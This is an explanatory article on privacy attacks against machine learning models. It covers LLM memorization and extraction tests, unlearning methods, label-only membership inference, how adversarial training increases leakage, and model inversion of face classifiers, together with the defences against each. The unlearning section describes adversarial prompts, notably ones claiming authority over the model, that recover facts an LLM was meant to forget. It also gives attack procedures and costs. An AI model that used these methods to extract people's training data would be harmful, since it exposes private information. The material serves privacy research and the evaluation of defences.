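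One method they criticize searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a given sentence, and treats success as proof that the model memorized the sentence. The method works on a well-known quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. When they tried it with Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, it also worked on a remark that a basketball player made three years later, during the 2026 NBA Finals.

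Their remedy is to compare each training passage with similar passages that the model can't have seen. They score every passage by the probability that the model generates it, and compute

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of unseen passages. Suppose there are 999 of them and four score at least as high as the passage in question. Then p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If the passage had also been unseen, and otherwise like the rest, it would have been equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of all 1,000. A researcher who claims memorization only when p is 1% or less will therefore wrongly accuse an unseen passage at most 1% of the time.

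The researchers tried this on OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training ended and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after it ended. With continuations of only 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages under greedy decoding. It also completed 1.84% of the 2024 passages, the false-positive rate, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be good prediction. With 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and one of the 2024 passages, which turned out to have been in the training data.

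This supports requiring longer matches, as Nasr and colleagues did for ChatGPT and Ahmed and colleagues did for books, with even longer ones. It counts against studies that rely on matches of a few words, and also against the view that extraction never proves memorization because a model can complete some text it hasn't seen, which almost never happens at 50 tokens.

For whole books, Cooper and colleagues compared each book with a newer one by the same author. For example, they compared *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after removing the newer book's quotations from Poe's "The Raven", which Llama had presumably trained on. They set the threshold at the highest score among the newer book's remaining passages. This method doesn't guarantee an error rate, because each threshold is based on a single comparison book.

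With Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds were between 10^(−27) and 10^(−21). By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and practically nothing of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. But a passage with a probability of 10^(−21) takes about 3 × 10^21 requests to produce with 95% confidence. At a thousand requests per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to reserve the term "extractable" for memorized passages that someone could actually obtain. With a limit of 100,000 requests, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable as exact copies and at least 18.7% as near copies.

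The other memorized passages aren't entirely harmless, because someone who has both the weights and the text can still carry out membership inference.

### Facts that survive unlearning

If a model has memorized something it shouldn't have, the developer can delete the data and retrain from scratch, but this is very expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning is meant to be a cheaper substitute. It changes the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, while keeping its other abilities.

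In *Can LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. A model can learn facts about these authors only from the benchmark's training data. Some of the methods adjust the model's weights, and others change only the prompt. The researchers asked the models plain questions, then tried prompts designed to recover the facts.

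According to *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*, a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026), these prompts recovered the facts in 72.8% to 84.3% of tests for the four methods that adjust the weights, compared with 87.5% for a model with no unlearning. These methods therefore lowered the recovery rate by only 3 to 15 percentage points when someone was deliberately trying to extract the facts. The most effective prompts claimed some kind of authority over the model.

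The exact percentages call for some caution because an automated judge decided whether each answer gave away the fact. When the researchers checked ten answers by hand, they agreed with the judge on seven, and the judge had made errors in both directions. A three-point difference between two methods may mean nothing. Successful unlearning should produce a drop from 87.5% to zero, which even a poor judge would have detected.

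何 also reports only 33 leaks in 1,116 tests in seven other languages and suggests that language may affect privacy protection. But those tests used plain questions, while the high rates come from hostile prompts in English, so the plain questions alone could explain the low figure. Some facts still leaked, especially in German and Spanish.

A model can also reveal a person's data through related facts. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn where Anna works, but it still stores which project she leads and which company runs that project. A question that connects these two facts reveals her employer. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, for five unlearning methods, such indirect questions recovered more than direct ones on most of the models tested.

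Unlearning may even leave a trace of its own. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack that works out which questions a developer made a model forget, using only the model's text answers and some of the data the model was meant to retain. The attack ranks candidate questions by how strongly the model refuses them. Someone who asks a company to remove their data could therefore draw attention to that data.

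In November 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested 23 unlearned models for knowledge about hacking, rather than personal data. Some of the models scored about as well as guessing on multiple-choice questions about computer security. The researchers then removed the answer letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) reports that 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had known before unlearning. In a few models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons was enough to make some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

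Anthropic's results show that a low score on ordinary questions is poor evidence of removal, for the same reason that ChatGPT's 0.02% was poor evidence that it hadn't memorized much. None of this shows that complete removal is impossible, and Inc. Russia points out that Anthropic's results apply only to the models and methods in the experiments.

### When European regulators count a model as anonymous

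The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, covers personal data but not anonymous data. If a trained model counts as anonymous, the people in its training data have no claims under that law over the model itself. Otherwise, they may be able to demand that the developer erase their data from it, which would require retraining or unlearning.

In Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, set out a test for whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous (EDPB, 2024). The model passes only if there is an insignificant likelihood both of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic means, and of obtaining such data through queries, "intentionally or not". National regulators decide case by case and must consider all the means that the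 developer or others are reasonably likely to use. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* adds that the developer must provide evidence that the model meets the test.

The words "intentionally or not" mean that the test covers attacks. An attack that costs $200 is surely a means that someone is reasonably likely to use, so a developer in 2023 could not have relied on the 0.02% rate under ordinary prompts alone. Likewise, passing only the standard questions is not enough for a model that has unlearned a person's data.

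A passage that would take 10^21 requests to obtain is a harder case. The likelihood of getting it through queries is insignificant by any standard, but the passage is still open to membership inference. The opinion refers to extracting or obtaining personal data, and regulators will have to decide whether confirming that a record was in the training data counts as either.

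## How training for robustness exposes membership

Attackers create adversarial examples by finding a small change to an input that makes a network mislabel it. The same search can test whether a photograph was in the training set, because training on a photograph tends to increase how much it must change before the network labels it differently.

The points where the label changes form the network's decision boundary. For a record x with correct label y, the distance to the boundary is

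dist(x, y) = min ‖x' − x‖ over all x' with f(x') ≠ y

where ‖x' − x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the network already gets x wrong, the distance is 0. The attacker picks a threshold τ and says "member" if

dist(x, y) > τ

Training lowers the loss on each training example, which raises the score of the correct class above the others and tends to push the boundary away. For a linear classifier with two classes, the link between confidence and distance is exact. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability p of more than 1/2, and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, the record lies at a distance of

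ln(p / (1 − p)) / ‖w‖

The numerator is the score that LiRA computes. With ‖w‖ = 2, a record with p = 99.3% has a score of 5 and lies 2.5 from the boundary, while a record with p = 88.1% has a score of 2 and lies 1 from it. The distance therefore gives the attacker the same information as the probability.

Deep networks are only roughly linear, so researchers had to check whether the link holds for them. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, measured the distances directly. The average distance in one heavily overfitted CIFAR-10 network was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. They also calculated a lower bound on the distance for 24 networks, using four sets of images. The average bound was higher for members in 23 of the 24, though sometimes only slightly (0.1036 against 0.1032 in one case). Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference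 Attacks via Adversarial Examples*, use a related quantity, an approximation of how much a network's output varies near its training examples.

### Membership from labels alone

Measuring the distance takes only labels, so the test also works on services that don't return probabilities. Attackers who saw only labels previously had only a crude attack, which classes an example as a member whenever the network labels it correctly. It can't distinguish members from non-members that the network also labels correctly. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) calls this the gap attack, because its success depends on the gap between training and test accuracy, and uses it as the baseline.

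For images, they estimated the distance with HopSkipJump, which searches for adversarial examples using only the network's predicted labels. For other data, they added random noise to a record, or flipped some of its yes-or-no entries, and counted how often the predicted label stayed the same. They set the thresholds on shadow models. On CIFAR-100, the distance attack was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for an attack that used the network's probabilities and 83.5% for the gap attack.

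The table below gives the accuracy of the attacks, in percent, on five other datasets, with equal numbers of members and non-members. MemGuard is a defence that alters the probabilities before the service returns them.

| Data | Gap attack | Probabilities, no defence | Probabilities, MemGuard | Labels only, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 53.2 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 57.8 |
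| Hospital records | 73.9 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 80.3 |
| Shopping records | 67.1 | 86.1 | 50.0 | 87.4 |
| Places visited | 72.1 | 92.6 | 50.0 | 89.2 |
| Census records | 58.7 | 59.9 | 50.0 | 58.7 |

On the digits and the shopping records, the label-only attack can outperform the attack that uses a list of probabilities. A label contains less information than that list, but the label-only attack makes many queries around each record, while the other attack makes one. On the census records, the label-only attack did no better than the gap attack.

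The attacks work with a reasonable number of queries. On CIFAR-10, the distance attack needed about 2,500 queries per image to match the best attack that uses the network's output probabilities. Choquette-Choo and colleagues put the cost of those queries at about 25 cents. With fewer than 300 queries, random noise worked better than HopSkipJump. Li and Zhang got an AUC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100 with only 131 queries, though on heavily overfitted networks. A cap on queries per account would slow attackers down, but they could open more accounts.

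Li and Zhang also describe an attack that never submits the record being tested. The attacker has the target network label similar images, trains a copy on those labels, and measures the copy's loss on the record. Members of the original training set tend to have a lower loss on the copy too, although the copy never trained on them. On one CIFAR-10 network, this attack had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for the gap attack. A company that watches for many near-identical queries would not notice this attack.

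The attacker may not need data similar to the training set to choose a threshold. Li and Zhang generated 100 images of pure noise, which weren't in the training set, and measured how far they had to perturb each one before the model changed its label. Thresholds between the 30th and 80th percentile of those distances all worked well.

### Defences that only disguise the probabilities

MemGuard uses adversarial examples as a defence. It adds noise to the network's probabilities, chosen to fool the classifier that an attacker would use to recognise members. It never changes the most probable label, so it can't affect an attack that uses only labels. In Li and Zhang's test on CIFAR-10, MemGuard cut the AUC of an attack on the probabilities from 0.87 to 0.52 and left the label-only distance attack at 0.87.

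An attacker who sees the probabilities also sees the winning label, so they should do at least as well as the gap attack. In the table, however, the attack on MemGuard's probabilities was right 50.0% of the time on the hospital records, no better than guessing, while the gap attack was right 73.9% of the time. This suggests that the attack on the probabilities was weak. MemGuard's developers had tested it with attacks tuned on undefended networks, where high confidence is a sign of membership. Choquette-Choo and colleagues note that the same mistake made several defences against adversarial examples look strong. They recommend the gap attack as a routine check, because a defence that appears to push leakage below it is probably hiding the leak.

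Adversarial regularization trains a network to fool a membership classifier while it learns its main task. In tests, it reduced the accuracy of an attack that uses the network's output probabilities to within 3 percentage points of guessing. Label-only attacks still did much better, because the training only slightly narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

These results are average accuracies on small training sets, from 1,000 to 30,000 records, where networks overfit heavily. They don't show how many members an attacker could identify while making few false accusations. The label-only attack that Aerni and colleagues used against HAMP is better evidence, because they measured it at a low false-positive rate. Choquette-Choo and colleagues also tested their attacks on unusual records alone, where accusations were always more reliable. Of the defences they tested, only differentially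 private training and a strong penalty on large weights prevented this, and both lowered test accuracy.

### When a network learns the neighbourhood of a record

Developers often train image networks on shifted or rotated copies of each picture to reduce overfitting, but this can make it easier to tell which pictures were in the training set. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on 2,500 images and added every copy shifted by up to a given number of pixels. With shifts of 5 pixels, test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, and the attacks based on probabilities and distance became less accurate. But an attack that submitted shifted copies of the record became more accurate, and did better than the attack on probabilities had done against the network trained without shifts.

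The network had learned to classify those particular copies of the pictures correctly. It was less overfitted to the originals and more overfitted to their neighbours. Adversarial training also uses neighbours of each picture, but it chooses the worst ones within the perturbation budget.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial training makes membership in the training set easier to detect. Adversarial training is meant to keep a network's predictions the same near any input, but the algorithm can only enforce this near the training examples. If the stability doesn't carry over to new inputs, an attacker can use it to distinguish training examples from other inputs.

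Robustness on CIFAR-10 carries over badly from training images to test images. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, one adversarially trained network withstood projected gradient descent on 96.1% of its training images but only 46.6% of test images. This difference of 49.5 points is the robust generalisation gap. For unaltered images, the gap between training and test accuracy was only 12.7 points.

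Song and colleagues used two simple attacks. One says "member" if the network gives the correct label of the unaltered image a high enough probability. The other first runs projected gradient descent on the image and then applies a threshold to the probability for the altered version. Against the adversarially trained network, the second attack was right 75.67% of the time. The attacker's advantage, which is zero for guessing and 100% for a perfect attack, is therefore

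2 × (0.7567 − 0.5) = 51.3%

Against a network with ordinary training, the attack using unaltered images worked better, with an accuracy of 57.43% and an advantage of 14.9%. The attack using adversarial images revealed almost nothing about membership, because the network misclassified every altered image, whether or not it had trained on the original.

Nearly all of the 51.3% follows from the robust generalisation gap. In *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms* (2020), an extended version of their earlier study, Yeom and colleagues analyse an attacker who alters the record and says "member" if the network still labels it correctly. They prove that if the attacker always finds a harmful alteration where one exists, the attacker's advantage equals the robust generalisation gap. On the CIFAR-10 network, this attack would have an advantage of 49.5%, so using the probabilities adds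 less than two points.

Yeom and colleagues also built an attack based on an input's distance to the decision boundary, which they measured in three ways and fed into a simple classifier. They report up to 90% accuracy on an image benchmark. Their training sets had at most a few thousand images each, which makes such attacks easier.

On CIFAR-10, the attacker doesn't need to run an adversarial search. The simple threshold on unaltered images was right 74.89% of the time, almost as often as the attack that used a search. So a company can't prevent the leak by blocking altered images.

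### Leakage follows the gap, not the robustness

Song and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,900 photographs of 38 people (Yale Face), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and smartphone motion data. They also tested TRADES and three methods that come with proofs, which calculate an upper limit on the loss that any alteration within the budget could cause and lower that limit during training. The table includes one of these three, interval bounds, which tracks the range of values each part of the network could take. Another row shows adversarial training with an added penalty that pulls the network's scores for altered and unaltered images together.

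All figures are percentages, and the advantage is that of the most accurate attack.

| Data and training | Altered training records right | Altered test records right | Unaltered test records right | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 96.1 | 46.6 | 87.3 | 51.3 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 76.1 | 46.5 | 88.0 | 34.2 |
| Faces, ordinary | 4.5 | 2.9 | 98.3 | 11.7 |
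| Faces, adversarial | 99.0 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 37.7 |
| Faces, interval bounds | 94.4 | 69.7 | 85.8 | 52.1 |
| Clothing, ordinary | 4.4 | 4.1 | 92.2 | 14.2 |
| Clothing, adversarial | 96.9 | 68.1 | 90.9 | 29.0 |
| Clothing, adversarial with penalty | 81.6 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 3.0 |
| Clothing, interval bounds | 82.6 | 78.4 | 86.3 | 5.3 |
| Phone sensors, ordinary | 33.6 | 29.7 | 96.6 | 10.7 |
| Phone sensors, adversarial | 92.5 | 73.8 | 92.5 | 20.3 |

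Adversarial training raised the attacker's membership inference advantage on every dataset, by a factor of 1.9 to 3.5. The largest increase in the study, a factor of about 4.5, came from training with interval bounds on the face dataset. There the attacker used the proven worst-case probability for each photograph, which was above the threshold for many more training images than test images.

On the clothing images, two networks were more robust than the ordinary one and also leaked less by this measure, so robustness and privacy don't always conflict. Adversarial training with the penalty got 78.7% of altered test images right, more than adversarial training alone, and the attacker's advantage was 3.0%, compared with 14.2% for the ordinary network. Interval bounds gave a similar result. Both networks were 5 to 6 points less accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered images.

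Results for TRADES on CIFAR-10 support the same point. TRADES matched adversarial training's accuracy on altered test images and was slightly more accurate on unaltered ones, but the attacker's advantage in inferring membership was 17 points lower. The two networks differ mainly in how well they resist attacks on their own training images. The adversarially trained network's extra robustness on those images did not improve its results on new images, and it helped the attacker infer membership.

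A network can leak its training examples in this way only if it can fit them and their neighbours. Interval bounds make this hard, and on the clothing pictures the network classified only 89.9% of its unaltered training images correctly. To test this explanation, Song and colleagues used another method with proofs to train a network on a fifth of CIFAR-10, since the smaller set is easier to fit. Attack accuracy rose from 71.5% with ordinary training to 78.5% at a budget of 0.75/255. At larger budgets the network could no longer fit its training images, and attack accuracy fell to 72.7% at 1.5/255.

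Network size had a similar effect. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, wider networks fitted more of the altered training images and leaked more. A budget of 8/255 took a network about four times as wide as a budget of 2/255 did. For a network that is large enough, a bigger budget means more leakage:

| Budget in training | Altered test images right (%) | Attacker's advantage (%) |
|---|---|---|
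| 2/255 | 82.2 | 33.1 |
| 4/255 | 70.0 | 44.9 |
| 8/255 | 46.6 | 51.3 |

The size of the alterations differs between rows, so the middle column doesn't show that the network trained at 2/255 is the most robust. Training with even that small budget more than doubled the attacker's advantage, which was 14.9% for ordinary training. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact budget. For the face networks, which were trained with 8/255, the best attacks used 9/255 or 10/255.

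If the gap between robustness on training images and on new images causes most of the leak, closing it should help. One option is to stop adversarial training early, since robustness on new images often stops improving long before robustness on the training images does. Adding generated training images might also help, as they raised robust accuracy in Wu and colleagues' experiments. But higher robust accuracy on test images doesn't prove that leakage is lower. The generator has usually learned from the same private images, and in Aerni and colleagues' tests, a network trained only on synthetic images still exposed most of the mislabelled canaries.

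Song and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which divides the network's scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This made their attacks less accurate. However, the scaling doesn't change any label, so each input stays the same distance from the decision boundary, and a label-only attack would work as well as before.

### How many examples the network has

Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proves that robust training can raise or lower leakage, depending on the perturbation budget and the number of training examples. The proof covers a simple case with two classes, where each value in an input is μ for one class and −μ for the other, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Hayes measures leakage by the loss gap, which is the average test loss minus the average training loss.

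The classifier is linear, with a limit on the size of each weight. Ordinary training pushes every weight to that limit and gives it the sign of the corresponding input value's average over the n training examples, with the sign of the values flipped for the second class. Adding or removing one example is most likely to change a weight when this average is close to a point where the weight switches sign. In ordinary training that point is 0, and the average is expected to be near μ. Robust training puts a switching point at ε_adv, because the attacker can shift every value by that much. If ε_adv is smaller than μ, this point is closer than 0 to where the average is likely to fall.

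As n grows, the main factor in the loss gap shrinks like

e^(−nμ² / 2σ²) for ordinary training

e^(−n(μ − ε_adv)² / 2σ²) for robust training

If ε_adv is half of μ, the second exponent is a quarter of the first, so robust training needs four times as many examples for the same reduction. With σ equal to μ, the robust classifier has the larger loss gap when there are two or more training examples. Both gaps approach zero as the number of training examples grows.

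At a budget of 2μ the comparison reverses, and the robust classifier has the smaller loss gap for any number of examples. But an attacker with this budget can turn a typical example of one class into a typical example of the other, so no classifier could be both accurate and robust against it. Hayes accepts that such inputs hardly count as adversarial examples, but says the analysis concerns only privacy and ordinary accuracy.

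His experiments on CIFAR-10 avoid this problem because they use a budget of 8/255. With 200 to 500 training images, the adversarially trained networks leaked less than the ordinary ones. As the training set grew, leakage fell in both, but it fell faster in the ordinary networks, and the adversarially trained ones ended up leaking more. The exceptions at small sizes are of limited practical use because a few hundred images are far too few to train a useful CIFAR-10 classifier. At realistic sizes, these experiments agree with those of Song and colleagues.

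### Typical records and exposed records

All of these comparisons measure an attacker's average accuracy, which can hide many false positives. One attack classifies an image as a member if the network still labels the altered version correctly. On the CIFAR-10 network, it finds 96.1% of members but also wrongly flags 46.6% of non-members. If 100 of 10,000 photographs were in the training set, it would flag about 96 correctly and 4,600 wrongly. A stricter threshold on the probability would produce fewer false positives, but Song and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest overall accuracy, so their figures don't show how many members an attacker with a stricter threshold would find.

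The average also doesn't show how much accuracy varied between kinds of images. The most accurate attack tested altered each image nine times, once toward each wrong class, and used a small classifier trained on the network's outputs. The classifier correctly judged whether an image was in the training set for 90.6% of the cats and 68.9% of the cars.

*On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) uses measurements for individual examples to dispute that robustness has to reduce privacy. It and the earlier studies could both be right, because they measure different things. A robust generalisation gap of 49.5 points makes training images as a group easy to distinguish from test images. The exposure of a particular photograph depends on how much the network's output would change if that photograph had been left out of training. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already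 expose the most vulnerable photograph almost every time, so adversarial training can hardly increase its exposure. Any increase has to come from photographs that ordinary training protects better.

In one small test of this kind, Song and colleagues removed ten training images at a time, retrained the network, and recorded how much its confidence in each removed image changed. Across 60 images, the changes were larger with adversarial training than with ordinary training. This supports their explanation, but they measured each change with only one retrained network, so randomness in training may account for some of it.

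LiRA would give a firmer answer, but its shadow models would also need adversarial training, because ordinarily trained ones would be a poor guide to the network under attack. Carlini and colleagues took 26 hours to train 256 shadow models. With adversarial training, at nine times the compute, the same number would take about ten days, and comparing budgets or training methods would take longer.

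## Reconstructing faces and the role of robust features

Adversarial training can make it easier to find out whether a photograph was in the training set, and may also make it easier to find out what the people in the training set look like. In model inversion, the attacker picks one of a classifier's classes, such as one person, and searches for an image that the classifier assigns to that class.

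The simplest search starts from a plain grey image and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the score of the chosen class:

x_next = clip(x_now + α × ∇ₓ Z_c(x_now))

Z_c is the network's raw score for class c, α is the step size, and clip keeps every pixel between black and white. The update is almost the same as in projected gradient descent, but without a perturbation budget. This similarity is a problem for the attacker because ordinary networks have adversarial examples close to almost any image. The search soon reaches a pattern that the network assigns to the chosen class but that looks like noise to a person.

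Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, were the first to connect inversion with adversarial training, which removes many of these nearby adversarial examples. They attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10. When they searched for a bird, an ordinary network labelled the image "bird" after 3 steps, long before it looked like one. An adversarially trained network of the same design needed 1,136 steps but produced a much clearer picture of a single bird. They also tried a search that settles coarse shapes before fine detail. This greatly improved the pictures from ordinary networks but not those from the adversarially trained one, which makes sense if fine noise was the main obstacle.

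Mejia and colleagues judged the pictures mostly by eye, and they had only one fully trained robust network. That network also fitted its training images more closely than the ordinary one (99.7% accuracy versus 95.7%), so robustness wasn't the only difference between the two. Later researchers attacked face classifiers.

### Searching among faces

Modern attacks add a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into a realistic face. The attacker leaves the generator G and the classifier f unchanged and searches for the numbers that produce a face of person c:

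min over z of loss(f(G(z)), c)

In the widely used Plug-and-Play Attack, the attacker generates many faces and keeps the ones that the classifier rates as most like the target. The attacker then adjusts the generator inputs that produced those faces for 50 steps, using gradients computed through the classifier and the generator, and selects the best results. Every image the search produces is a face, so it can't drift into noise. The attack needs the classifier's weights to compute the gradients. Some other attacks need only the classifier's output probabilities or labels, but researchers have tested those mainly on low-resolution images.

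The generator is trained on a public collection of faces that includes none of the targets. It supplies general knowledge of what faces look like, while the details specific to the target come from the classifier. The attacker gets a likeness of the person rather than a copy of any training photograph.

To score the results, researchers train an independent classifier, the evaluator, on the same people. They count a reconstruction as successful if the evaluator's top prediction is the target. For 530 celebrities, random guessing would succeed 0.2% of the time. Against an undefended network, the Plug-and-Play Attack succeeded 88.2% of the time and a newer attack 98.7%. A second measure uses FaceNet, a network that turns each face into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar faces. The measure is the distance between the reconstruction's list and that of the closest training photograph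 of the target.

### Does memorization expose faces?

Several defences rest on the idea that a classifier exposes faces because its internal values depend too heavily on its training images. Torp, Smith and Breuer of Dartmouth College tested this idea with three experiments in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*.

They first measured the dependence in networks that used these defences with HSIC, which is near zero when two quantities are unrelated. HSIC was about 72 throughout the undefended network. A defence called TL-DMI, which adjusts only the later layers of a pretrained network to the private photographs, cut the attack's success rate to 19.0% but left HSIC between 72 and 73. BiDO, a defence designed to reduce HSIC, raised it slightly. With different settings, BiDO reduced HSIC to between 1 and 9 in the first three of the network's four blocks of layers,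 but the attack still succeeded 81.5% of the time.

This result is clearer evidence against HSIC as a measure of information than against the idea behind it. In the modified network, HSIC was 9.3 in the third block but still 71.8 in the last block, which receives only the third block's output. Any information the last block holds about a photograph must have passed through the third, so the low values earlier in the network can't mean that the information was gone.

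In the second experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels so that each name was attached to a random mix of people's photographs. The network could learn these labels only by memorizing individual photographs, and it did so with 99.6% accuracy. Inversion failed on this network, with an average FaceNet distance of 1.249, compared with 0.768 for a network with correct labels. Memorizing photographs is not enough for this attack to work. But the attack searches for what the photographs in a class have in common, and the shuffled classes had no common face.

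In the third experiment, the researchers kept the same 2.2% of pixel positions in every photograph, blanked the rest and trained a new network on the result. The network reached 91.0% test accuracy, and the attack succeeded against it 59.2% of the time. The attack succeeded 63.4% of the time against an ordinary network that they had stopped training early, at 91.7% accuracy, so hiding nearly all of the pixels made little difference.

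Some published privacy guarantees, other than differential privacy, limit how precisely an attacker can estimate training images. These guarantees are as strong as possible for the blanked pixels, but they cover only attackers whose estimates are correct on average whatever the images contain. They don't cover an attacker who uses a face generator, because the generator biases the estimates toward images that look like faces.

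The network still received a lot of information about each person. Each photograph had 50,176 pixels, and 2.2% of them is about 1,100, as many as in a picture of 33 by 33 pixels, which can be enough to recognise someone. The experiment shows that the share of hidden pixels is a poor measure of privacy, but it doesn't show that a network could expose a face it had received no information about.

### Classifiers that rely on faint patterns

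Torp and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on non-robust features. These are faint patterns that predict a label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. If a classifier recognises a person mainly by these patterns, an attacker's search will recover them and miss the visible face. If it relies instead on the shape of the eyes and nose, the search will move toward a recognisable likeness.

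They tested this by running AutoAttack on networks with three defences against inversion. Almost all the networks had zero robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, so the researchers used much smaller budgets. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, these were about 0.64, 0.13 and 0.003 of a step. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so the resulting accuracies measure how much the networks rely on faint patterns more than how exposed they are to a realistic attack.

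The table gives percentages for one network design. MID is a defence that limits how much information reaches the final layer. Anti-adversarial training, in the last row, is the researchers' own method.

| Network | Test accuracy | Inversion success | Robust accuracy, 0.64 steps | Robust accuracy, 0.13 steps | Robust accuracy, 0.003 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.8 | 88.2 | 12.2 | 89.9 | 96.0 |
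| BiDO | 92.8 | 78.0 | 12.1 | 84.7 | 92.3 |
| MID | 95.0 | 39.1 | 0.6 | 77.0 | 92.8 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.7 |
| Anti-adversarial training | 93.9 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.9 |

Across 18 networks, either undefended or using BiDO, MID or TL-DMI, they fitted the formula

inversion success = b₀ + b₁ × test accuracy + b₂ × R₁ + b₃ × R₂ + b₄ × R₃

where R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the robust accuracies at the three budgets. The formula accounts for about 93% of the variation in inversion success. A version that keeps every prediction between 0% and 100% scores 0.95 on a related measure, pseudo-R². Its predictions were off by 4.2 percentage points on average.

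The fit is close, but it has five adjustable numbers for 18 networks. The researchers conclude that test accuracy adds little once robust accuracy is known. Their estimate of b₁ is close to zero, but its margin of error is about 1 in either direction, so each extra point of test accuracy could still come with an extra point of inversion success.

A correlation also can't show that reliance on faint patterns protects faces, so the researchers designed a training method to increase that reliance. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep the right label when an attacker alters a photograph. Anti-adversarial training rewards it for switching to the label that the alteration points to:

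min over weights of E[loss(f(x), y) + λ × min over allowed δ of loss(f(x + δ), y')]

y' is a randomly chosen wrong person, δ is the alteration, and λ weights the second term. The first term keeps the network accurate on ordinary photographs. Suppose x is a photograph of Anna and y' is Ben. The algorithm finds the faint alteration that moves the current network furthest toward "Ben", then trains the network to output "Ben" for the altered photograph. The label becomes harder to predict from the visible face and easier to predict from the faint pattern.

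The researchers trained ten networks and randomly assigned five of them to anti-adversarial training. Inversion succeeded 84% of the time against the ordinary networks and 6.5% against the others. Because the assignment was random, the anti-adversarial training must have caused the drop. It could have made the visible face less important, as the researchers argue, or made the attacker's search harder in some other way.

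The protection makes the network easier to fool. Under Square, the attack in AutoAttack that needs only query access, the undefended network kept 89.4% accuracy at the largest of the three small budgets, while the anti-adversarially trained one kept only 10.1%. Both networks were almost defenceless at 8/255, so a developer who expects attackers to make changes that large would lose little robustness by using this method. It is unsuitable for anyone who needs a robust classifier.

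### Stronger attacks on the same networks

The formula didn't fit defences that work by disrupting the attacker's search, and Torp and colleagues hadn't expected it to. But a defence against adversarial examples that only hides the gradient can look strong until someone adapts the attack. The same three researchers later tested whether this also happens with inversion in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026). They made two simple changes to the Plug-and-Play Attack, multiplying its initial step size by ten and replacing its loss function.

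One of the replacements counters a defence called NegLS, which makes the classifier overconfident. With the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient for the target's score is

p − 1

where p is the probability that the classifier gives the target. As p approaches 1, the gradient vanishes, and the search stops before the face is a good likeness. The new loss changes the gradient to about

p − 1.05

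so at p = 1 it is still −0.05, and the search continues.

The table shows the percentage of successful reconstructions for one network design and the same celebrity dataset. The "strongest attack" column gives the best result among the standard attack and two adapted ones. The last column gives the standard attack's results when an adversarially trained evaluator rescores the same images.

| Network | Standard attack | Strongest attack | Standard attack, robust evaluator |
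|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3 | 96.9 | 46.3 |
| BiDO | 75.4 | 87.6 | 49.4 |
| TL-DMI | 15.1 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| NegLS | 10.5 | 69.2 | 6.9 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1 | 87.3 | 23.2 |
| MixUp | 48.8 | 90.6 | 33.1 |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 43.0 | 63.2 | 90.1 |
| Anti-adversarial training | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.2 |

Trap-MID plants a hidden trigger in the classifier as a decoy for the attacker's search. MixUp trains on blends of two photographs and is a common way to improve accuracy, not a privacy defence.

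On this dataset, the changes multiplied measured leakage by between 1.16 (BiDO) and 6.59 (NegLS) for every network except the anti-adversarially trained one. That network's protection therefore doesn't seem to depend on the standard attack's loss or step size, though a different attack might still succeed against it. On a second celebrity dataset, attack success against NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

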